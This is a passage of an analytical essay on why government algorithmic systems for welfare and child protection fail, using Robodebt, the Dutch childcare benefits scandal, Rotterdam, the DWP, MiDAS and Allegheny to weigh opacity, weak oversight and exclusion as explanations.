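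Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated several such systems, says it remains unclear how large a role the algorithm played, though Wolfsen's description makes it sound central. Much of the harm came from people and from the law, and outsiders could see some of those causes far better than others.

| Source of harm | What it did | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Sent high-scoring applications to an official, with nationality as one indicator | Very little before the authority's findings in 2020 |
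| Anti-fraud team | Treated the clients of suspect agencies as probable fraudsters | One case, in the ombudsman's 2017 report |
| Benefits law | Made parents repay everything after a small error | The statute and the published rulings |
| Debt collection | Refused payment plans to parents with a "deliberate intent or gross negligence" label | The refusals, but not the internal policy behind the label |

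The anti-fraud team reached bad conclusions without an algorithm. It visited sixteen childminders at the Eindhoven agency in November 2013 and found no evidence of fraud, but the following April the tax office still classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Nearly all of them were dual nationals. In many such cases, officials presumed without supporting figures that 80 percent of the parents were guilty.

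The law then made accusations, and many honest mistakes, financially ruinous. As the tax office and the courts applied the rule, a family that had received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove it had paid €200 of its own share would have to repay the full €10,000. The model could select such a family for review by an official, but it didn't set the penalty. About 8,000 parents got into trouble through small errors, such as a missing signature.

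Opacity is a poor explanation for this part of the scandal. Anyone could read the statute, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, openly upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In November 2010, the lower house of parliament asked the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith, and the minister replied that the law didn't allow it. But parliament couldn't see how many families the rule was ruining, or that the tax office was using nationality to decide whom to check.

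Some people inside the office could see the failure. An employee who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 told a supervisor several times that the office was treating parents unfairly. Sandra Palmen, a staff lawyer, warned in 2017 that the office was acting unlawfully. The public learned of these warnings only in 2019 and 2020. Supporters of the opacity view can reasonably argue that the warnings would have been much harder to ignore if they had been public, but the managers who ignored them knew enough to act.

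The tax office also kept a fraud blacklist, separate from the risk model, though accounts of the scandal sometimes merge the two. The blacklist covered 270,000 people over more than six years, and the authority fined the office a further €3.7 million for it, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The office didn't tell people they were on the list and typically refused them the instalment plans that other taxpayers got, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for 'unprecedented' GDPR violation*. People who were refused a plan therefore had no way of knowing that there was a list to challenge.

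Redress has taken longer than many of the original investigations. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service. The agency in charge had assessed almost all of them by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. According to figures the government gave the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), about 60 percent received that minimum, the average was about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised victims, well above the 26,000 parents usually said to have been falsely accused, presumably in part because the scheme also compensates parents whom the harsh rule hurt.

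Parents can still claim further damages, but by March 2026 only 1,069 had chosen MijnHerstel, one of the main routes for doing so. By the middle of the year, press reports that some parents had received too much had prompted questions in parliament, and a minister responded to them in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) was also still reporting on efforts to give parents their own files in a letter of 17 March.

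### What it took to test Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, it used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank them by risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived in a home.

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years trying to obtain Rotterdam's system. The city first released the source code, a list of variables and its own performance evaluations, and later the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but it had accidentally left the data, without names or addresses, in the code that drew them. The journalists contacted dozens of cities and only Rotterdam gave them this much access, though Amsterdam later opened a welfare model to them too.

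The model is an example of what Burrell means by complexity. It combined 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Nobody could read through that and say why one woman had scored 0.7. But the journalists could still test it. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else, and compared the scores. Women scored higher, as did parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch.

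This test shows that the model treated otherwise identical people differently. The city never supplied accuracy figures by group, so the test can't show whether the model was wrong about how often each group broke the rules. The training data also didn't represent everyone on welfare in Rotterdam.

The model's overall accuracy was poor. In Rotterdam's own evaluation, it was 50 percent better than choosing people at random. If random checks caught 10 rule-breakers in every 100 people, the model's choices would include 15, and the other 85 would be investigated despite having broken no rules. Even the 15 might not have cheated, because the city counted unintentional breaches as fraud. The city's code also contained a script to test for bias by gender, age and district, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used it. This was opacity of the fourth kind, at least until later internal checks found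 bias that the city couldn't remove.

Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, more than a year before the journalists had all their material. The chapter by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* says that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after the journalists' report, but its own table lists the model as in service from 2018 to 2021. So the case better illustrates how hard it is to inspect a system than how exposure can end its use.

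Van Schie and colleagues also argue that anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare policy could have predicted the bias without seeing the code, from input categories such as language courses, neighbourhood, motherhood and past partners. This makes the model's complexity less of an excuse. But their list of inputs came from a public letter that a Rotterdam alderman wrote in 2021, about four years after the city adopted the system. Such a list is useful to outsiders only if they get it in time, and it can't show how strongly each input affects the score.

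### What Britain's welfare department discloses

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has become much more open, but it is still hard to find out what its models do. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, a model has scored these requests for fraud risk and referred the riskiest to staff. In an earlier answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister ruled out publishing details of the algorithms. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, took legal action to get some of them. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* states the opacity view plainly: "Without full and proper transparency and independent scrutiny, these biases remain hidden".

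In July 2025 the DWP published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals for a check as UK nationals, and staff then refused about the same share of referrals in both groups. So for the same number of requests, more than twice as many non-UK nationals went through a check and then got their money. This was an inconsistency by the department's own standard, and it promised to retrain the model. Applicants aged 55 to 65 had a stronger complaint, because the model referred them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, though staff refused their referrals only 0.58 times as often.

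The harm to an honest applicant was usually small. The median delay was one day, which matters to someone who can't buy food but is much less serious than a Dutch repayment demand. People who reported an illness were also much less likely than others to have their requests referred, which counts against one common suspicion, at least for this model. Secrecy had made it impossible to confirm or dispel any of the fears about the model.

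Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department measured. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions, so the department published nothing on race, sex or disability as the law defines them. It cannot disclose error rates that it lacks the data to calculate. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

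Even the published figures are hard to interpret. The department says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the figure is impossible. The high-risk half would have the same fraud rate as the model's referrals, so the whole sample would have at least half that rate, and the model could be at most twice as effective. Presumably the department sampled both groups at the same rate or reweighted the results, but an outsider can't tell which.

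An official transparency record followed in December 2025, also under the title *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, its architecture and how representative its training data are. It relied on an exemption for information that could hamper the prevention of crime. The exemption has some justification for details such as which answers raise a score, since a fraudster could change those answers, but nobody can use an error rate for pensioners to cheat the system. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who points out that people can challenge such an exemption under freedom of information law but have no equivalent route for these records.

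Another option is to let a watchdog see what the public can't. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model's treatment of foreign nationals and closed the matter in August 2026. The department had shown it classified material and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor. That assurance is compatible with the 2.27 figure, because other inputs can correlate closely with nationality. Outsiders can't check the classified material, so they have to rely on the watchdog's judgement of it.

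In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals had proved correct, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model on live claims to choose which ones staff should review.

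Both statements can be true, because the DWP maintains that claim reviews "are not fraud investigations". Yet the October answer included these reviews in a list of measures against fraud and error. The department could also have given Spencer the referral rates for advances that it had published the year before. An MP who asked about "reviews" might have learned more, but would first have had to know the department's vocabulary. Claimants are in an even worse position, because people whom automation selects for a review get a demand for documents "with minimal explanation", according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. However, the public learned of this model while it was still on trial, whereas the fairness assessment of the advances model took four years to appear.

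### Are human decisions any easier to inspect?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms are comparing them with an imaginary alternative, because human decisions are opaque too. An employer who turns down a woman may hide the reason or sincerely not know it. Nobody can rerun the employer's judgement with only the applicant's sex changed, but an investigator can run that test on an algorithm as often as they like. On this argument, replacing officials with models could make discrimination easier to prove.

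The Dutch scandal supports this objection. Officials presumed that 80 percent of parents were guilty, which did enormous damage, and outsiders had to reconstruct that presumption years later from memos and testimony. In Rotterdam, by contrast, journalists who had the model could directly measure the effect of gender. Removing the model doesn't solve the problem, because caseworkers may hold the same suspicions and leave fewer traces of them.

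But Kleinberg and his co-authors say their argument works only if the law makes organisations keep the training data, record what they told the algorithm to predict, and let investigators test it. Rotterdam took nearly two years to provide most of this and supplied the training data by accident. The British department still withholds a description of its data. Without access, the fact that an algorithm can be tested doesn't help the people it scores, so the objection becomes an argument for disclosure.

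A faulty model can also affect more people than a prejudiced caseworker can. The caseworker affects only the people whose cases she handles, and a colleague may judge the same case differently. Rotterdam's model ranked everyone on welfare in the city, so a fault in it could affect them all.

Most of these systems combine a model with a person, and an outsider has to understand both. The Dutch official knew that an application had scored highly but not why. In Britain, the department doesn't tell staff that the model made a referral, so that they won't defer to it. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but it also means that the official can't tell a claimant why her request needed checking.

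## The view that failures last because no one with power checks the system

In the Dutch case, a staff lawyer warned in 2017 that the tax office was acting unlawfully, but the office carried on. People who blame weak oversight think such warnings are usually ignored. They agree that secrecy delays the discovery of errors, but argue that finding an error achieves little until someone with the power and responsibility to stop the system learns of it.

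Anyone checking a system needs information, authority and a duty to act, but large organisations often give these to different people. In the invented benefits office, the investigator learns about the late payslip but can't change the model. The director could switch the model off but sees only how much money it has recovered. Both can do their jobs competently while the office keeps suspending shift workers' benefits. A newspaper story would give them more information but wouldn't change who has the authority or the duty to act.

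If weak oversight keeps failures going, they can continue after the errors become public until someone forces the organisation to stop, whereas the opacity view implies that they should end fairly soon after exposure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people, continued for almost three years after newspapers had widely reported its mistakes.

### Why nobody answers for the computer

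In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone responsible for harm done with computers. One of her main examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

She calls one barrier "many hands". Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the overdoses, and no single person's mistake fully explains them. Several people may be at fault in such a case, but each can blame the others.

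Bugs are another barrier. Every large program contains some, so people come to treat them as inevitable and no one's fault. Nissenbaum accepts that software can't be perfect, but she doesn't think this excuses harmful errors that better practice would have prevented.

People also blame the computer itself. When a clerk tells a customer that "the computer made a mistake", the excuse is plausible because the computer now does work that clerks used to do, and the customer stops looking for whoever chose its rules.

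The remaining barrier Nissenbaum identifies is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of owners while their licences disclaim responsibility for damage. She would make producers of consumer software, and of software that can seriously affect people's lives, pay for the harm it does even without proof that they were careless.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a different problem, in which the human nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. Much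 of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors rather than the automation that had left them out of practice.

In the problem of many hands, so many people share responsibility for a system that no one gets blamed for its failures. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over the system takes the blame. In both cases, the people who could change the system feel little pressure to do so. The crumple zone may be worse, because disciplining an operator looks like accountability.

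### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australians who receive benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office as a total for the year or for a period of employment. To compare the two, Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.

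Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and draws benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing in them. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the scheme calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income for the half of the year when she earned nothing.

Suppose, to simplify the benefit rules, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450, so the scheme counts an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 percent penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

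Averaging understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked and overstates it by A$1,000 in each fortnight she didn't, so her annual total is exactly right. But she received benefits only in the second half of the year, when averaging overstated her income every fortnight, so every error in that period counted against her. The same will tend to happen to anyone who uses benefits as intended, to cover periods when work dries up.

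If her employer had reported the dates she worked, the scheme would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year instead. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who studied the method for the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings. The Australian tax year starts in July, halfway through the academic year, so a student who graduates in December and starts work in January is in much the same position as the woman in the example.

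### From a budget idea to 20,000 letters a week

The former judge Catherine Holmes led that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), traces the idea for the scheme to employees of the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits. The government had promised to cut its debt, and the new minister for social services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

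A separate department, the Department of Social Services (DSS), was responsible for benefits policy and law. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff warned that the resulting debts could be wrong. In February 2015, DHS officials passed on some of this, telling ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

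By 3 March, the officials drafting the cabinet proposal had left out the warning. They didn't mention averaging, wrote that no legislation was required, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved the proposal three weeks later, among 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

Holmes didn't find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The proposal still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A lawful version would have needed parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Parliament might well have refused, so by leaving out the legislation, the officials also avoided the most powerful check on the plan.

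DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and amounts. After DHS fully launched the online version in September 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The people who received the letters now had to disprove the debt. They needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

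Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have predicted that averaging would decide most of the cases where people did not. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme. Some had logged in and confirmed their employer's figure, which was correct for the year, but DHS had not warned them that it would use their answer to calculate a debt.

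This case had no operator of the kind Elish describes, because DHS had removed most of the officials who might have filled that role. The recipient was now the person closest to the system, and had to do the checking and take the blame. Holmes wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

### Checks that "did not or could not" work

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and an account of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining the fault in averaging. Anyone in government could now have found out about the problem. Part of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme covers the bodies that might then have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

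The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had the best chance to check the system. He opened an inquiry, and DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. DSS gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", with no statute or case to support it. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS officials gave him the 2014 opinion and said DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that opportunity.

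Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the Robodebt system had many technical problems but that its rules reflected the legal requirements, and the Department of Human Services resumed operating it. For two years, ministers used his report to rebut criticism from the press, academics, opposition politicians and a Senate committee. A review that wrongly clears a system can be worse than no review, because later critics have to rebut the reviewer as well as the department.

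People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS obeyed each ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's income. It disagreed with the rulings but didn't appeal, although its own guidelines suggested it should. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so its reasoning in one successful case was of little help to the next claimant.

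In August 2018, the external law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that Holmes concluded the legal teams at both departments "did not 'uniformly display a professional ethos'".

| Who | Information | Authority | Duty to act |
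|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee | No mention of averaging in the proposal | Could reject the scheme | Yes |
| Ombudsman | The 2014 advice, with a false explanation | Could investigate and recommend | Yes |
| Tribunal members | The facts of individual cases | Could cancel one debt at a time | Only in the case before them |
| Charities and journalists | Wrong debts, from late 2016 | None | None |
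| The two departments | Legal advice and tribunal rulings | Could stop the scheme | Yes, including a legal duty to consider the rulings |
| Federal Court | Full argument, once someone sued | Could declare the method invalid | Yes, once someone sued |

The departments' row counts against the simplest version of the oversight view, because the departments had the information, the authority and the duty, and continued anyway. Those three things aren't enough unless the checker also wants to act on them, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* requires. A department that has promised A$1.1 billion in savings has an obvious reason not to want to act.

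The opacity view also explains part of this case, since unpublished rulings and confidential legal advice protected the scheme. But secrecy doesn't explain why the scheme survived the coverage of early 2017. By then the online scheme had raised averaged debts against about 99,000 people, out of a final total of about 433,000. Some of the others received debts under the earlier manual version, but a large share of the demands probably came after the error was widely known.

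### How it ended

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS then recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without having to defend its method and get a ruling, much as it had dealt with the tribunal. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice.

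He replied in September that averaged figures could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady throughout the period. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared in November that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the government's unlawful demands on 433,000 people at a total of at least A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,070 per person. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

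Victims had also brought a class action, which they first settled for about A$112 million in compensation. Their lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that officials had known of the legal problem. In June 2026, Beach, a Federal Court judge, approved a further A$475 million. He described the scheme as "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight". The settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued.

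About 125,000 people registered, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After the A$35 million that Beach awarded to the company that financed the lawsuit, the average payment would be roughly A$3,500. The funder has taken its payout to the appeals court (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to protect victims' compensation from tax and benefit income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

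Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which initially decided to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission reconsidered. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime.

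Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would repair specific checks. Officials would have to attach legal advice to cabinet proposals, record why they left an opinion in draft, and do their best to help the Ombudsman. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level rulings. Holmes also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Holmes was cautious about how much the recommendations could achieve, because she thought that depended on the government of the day and that "culture is set from the top down".

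### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' records with employers' and decide who had committed fraud. MiDAS sent suspects an online questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer used, and treated anyone who didn't reply as guilty. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to claimants who sued, MiDAS also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

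The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants had gone to court. Robert Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results of the agency's review of its decisions. An early check of 22,427 automated findings showed that 93 percent were wrong. The full review showed that 85 percent of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

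The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't show how much the staff helped, since they may have handled different kinds of cases. But 44 percent of the accusations involving staff were still wrong, so having a human somewhere in the process was not enough. The state refunded money it had wrongly taken and in 2022 agreed to pay a further US$20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

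Several of the same checks were missing or ineffective in both places.

| Missing check | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| An official confirms the facts before an accusation | Dropped for most cases | Absent from 40,195 findings |
| The agency makes sure the person has received the notice | Letters went to old addresses and online accounts | Questionnaires went to disused online accounts |
| The agency has to prove its case | Recipients had to disprove the debt | No reply counted against the claimant |
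| Someone measures the error rate early | DHS expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilot | The full review came after almost two years of automated findings |
| Successful challenges lead to a change in the method | DHS corrected individual debts | Automated findings continued until after claimants sued |

### What carries over to learned models

The Information Age article *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* treats the inquiry's findings as a warning about the government's use of both automation and AI. Robodebt may seem an odd case to use against AI, because its calculation was long division that a spreadsheet could have done, and it learned nothing from data.

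This seems fair for the institutional failures. A department can hide legal advice, make people prove their innocence and quietly concede every appeal whether its software divides annual income by 26 or runs 500 decision trees. Both methods can also lead to accusations based on guesses. Robodebt treated a person's earnings as steady, and a fraud model predicts that she will behave like people with similar records.

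*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with A. Feder Cooper and other colleagues, argues that machine learning strengthens the barriers she had identified. A developer may now build on data and models from several other organisations, so even more people have a hand in the system. Developers can also dismiss a learned model's mistakes as the unavoidable errors of any statistical method, which is an even easier excuse than a bug.

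The legal challenge to Robodebt may be hard to repeat against a system that uses risk scores. Robodebt applied a rule, income averaging, and a court could declare that averaging never proves a debt. But if a risk score of 0.7 is well calibrated, three in ten people who receive it are innocent, so one innocent person's case doesn't show that the model is faulty. A challenger would need error rates for many people, which may not be available. The hospital cleaner also has no document that can refute a score the way a payslip can refute an averaged income.

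A fraud model that passes a review may start making different errors after the developer retrains it, or when the people applying for benefits change, so somebody has to keep checking it. In Robodebt, by contrast, one competent legal review in 2015 would have been enough to catch the fault in income averaging, because that fault stayed the same for four years.

Many machine-learning fraud models only choose whom to investigate, whereas Robodebt calculated the debt itself. With those models, an official could notice a mistake before anyone gets a bill. The EU's AI Act relies partly on such people to oversee high-risk systems, but an overworked official with no power over the model could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for its errors.

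## The view that failures begin with excluding the people affected

People who blame exclusion think that disclosure and oversight usually come too late, after an agency has decided what a system is for without hearing from the people it will affect. For example, a competent reviewer can tell a benefits office whether its fraud model works as promised, but she probably won't ask whether the office should be looking for fraud at all, because she wasn't hired to.

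### Knowledge and power

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, makes this case in *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about American systems that ration welfare, housing and child protection. She argues that agencies subject poor people to tools that better-off people would never tolerate. Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) begins with an airport body scanner. The operator presses a button for male or female, and the scanner compares the traveller with the pattern for that choice. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, gets flagged for a search whichever button the operator presses. The scanner works as intended, but its designers evidently didn't have such travellers in mind.

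The case for participation combines two arguments, one about knowledge and one about power. The first is that affected people know which records are wrong and which proxies mislead, as shift workers know about late payslips. Leaving them out therefore makes the system worse even by the agency's own standards, and the agency can fix this fairly easily by asking them.

The power argument is more demanding because it would give the people affected some authority over whether a system is built. The developer earns money by building the system, and the agency's managers have promised results, so neither has much reason to ask whether it should exist. The people it will score do have reason to ask, but consulting them only about details leaves that question out. Legislators and campaigners sometimes raise it too, but they have less to lose if they drop it.

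In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish participation that improves an algorithm from participation in which a community explores what it wants. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that built speech recognition from its community's recordings and kept control of the data. They also warn that organisations can use participation to make a decision look legitimate.

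### How the Allegheny tool works

Both arguments apply to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. Teachers, relatives and anonymous neighbours call a hotline to report that a child may be in danger. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The tool gives each of these other reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The county received 11,751 of them in 2017.

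The first version used more than 100 facts about each child, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The facts came from 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and jail bookings. The tool used them to estimate the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't.

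The screener saw only the highest score in the household, so if one child scored 12 and another 16, the screener saw 16. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites the criticism that this makes families "risky by association".

An investigation is now the default when the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors often override this default. Under the first version, they sent only 61 percent of the cases labeled mandatory for investigation. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

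### What the county decided before anyone wrote code

In 2014 the county invited proposals for "decision-support tools and predictive analytics". It received 15 and chose one from a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The county had already specified the kind of solution in its invitation, so it only had to decide which model to build.

The county could have used much the same records to find families who needed help, and it later did. Its Hello Baby programme uses a model to decide which new parents should hear about voluntary support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the two systems and points out that a false positive in Hello Baby sends a family information it didn't need, while one in the screening tool can send an investigator to a family's home. Before anyone set a threshold, the choice of problem had largely determined how much harm an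 error could do.

No database records which children are truly neglected, so the team chose to predict two proxies, removal from home and repeat reports. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) objects that a removal doesn't prove maltreatment and depends on decisions by caseworkers and others in the system. The county replies that a judge orders removals after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency.

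The county defended repeat reports as independent too, because they come from the community. But Eubanks's book describes neighbours and former partners who call such hotlines out of spite. About one in eight of the county's neglect reports between 2010 and 2019 was anonymous, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The county stopped using repeat reports as a proxy in November 2018, and later explained that high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

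A parent with a vindictive ex could have told the county this in 2014. That is good evidence for the knowledge argument, although the county eventually worked it out itself, probably after scoring more than 20,000 reports.

The designers also had to decide which errors to tolerate. They set the threshold for "mandatory" investigation to catch as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury as possible. Most people would agree that missing such a child is far worse than investigating a family needlessly. But needless investigations are common. Under the first version, the county investigated 41 percent of neglect reports and opened a case after about 39 percent of those investigations. At 2017's volume, that is roughly 4,800 investigations a year, of which about 2,900 would end without a case.

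The tool didn't create the burden that investigations place on families who have done nothing wrong, since the share of reports investigated rose by less than a percentage point in its first year. But the county's impact evaluation, which covered accuracy, workload, consistency and disparities, didn't include that burden.

### Who counted as the community

Allegheny County prepared very well compared with the agencies in the Dutch and Australian cases. The county Department of Human Services' current page on its tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists a competitive procurement, an ethical review and two outside evaluations. The county spent $1.19 million on developing the tool, about a third of which went to the evaluators.

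The county also held six meetings about the project. Three were early sessions to get feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open meetings, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. The county says feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but gives no example with that claim.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena examine 22 documents on three public systems, eight of them about Allegheny. They find that no affected family appears as a participant in any of them, although families are the subjects of the data. The outsiders named in the Allegheny documents are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, so "community" came to mean professionals who deal with families.

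The county's process evaluation mostly supports this. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) lists the outside people its evaluators interviewed, and no parents are among them. The judge they interviewed said she couldn't assess the algorithm but trusted the people who had presented it. Another interviewee said the county's presentation hadn't changed in two years, which suggests it was mainly meant to inform people. A call screener on the county's staff also thought screeners should have been able to contribute to the design.

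However, the evaluation also mentions "consumer groups" at the meetings. These were presumably organisations of people who use the county's services, so some affected parents may have been in the room. It also records that people raised the possibility that the tool could worsen "racial or socioeconomic disparities", so Pandey and Saxena slightly overstate their case when they say the official documents contain no trace of the objection about poverty. The recorded reply was about making decisions more consistent and reducing screeners' implicit bias. The county then had the role of race analysed and left race out of the model, but the evaluation describes no similar exercise for poverty.

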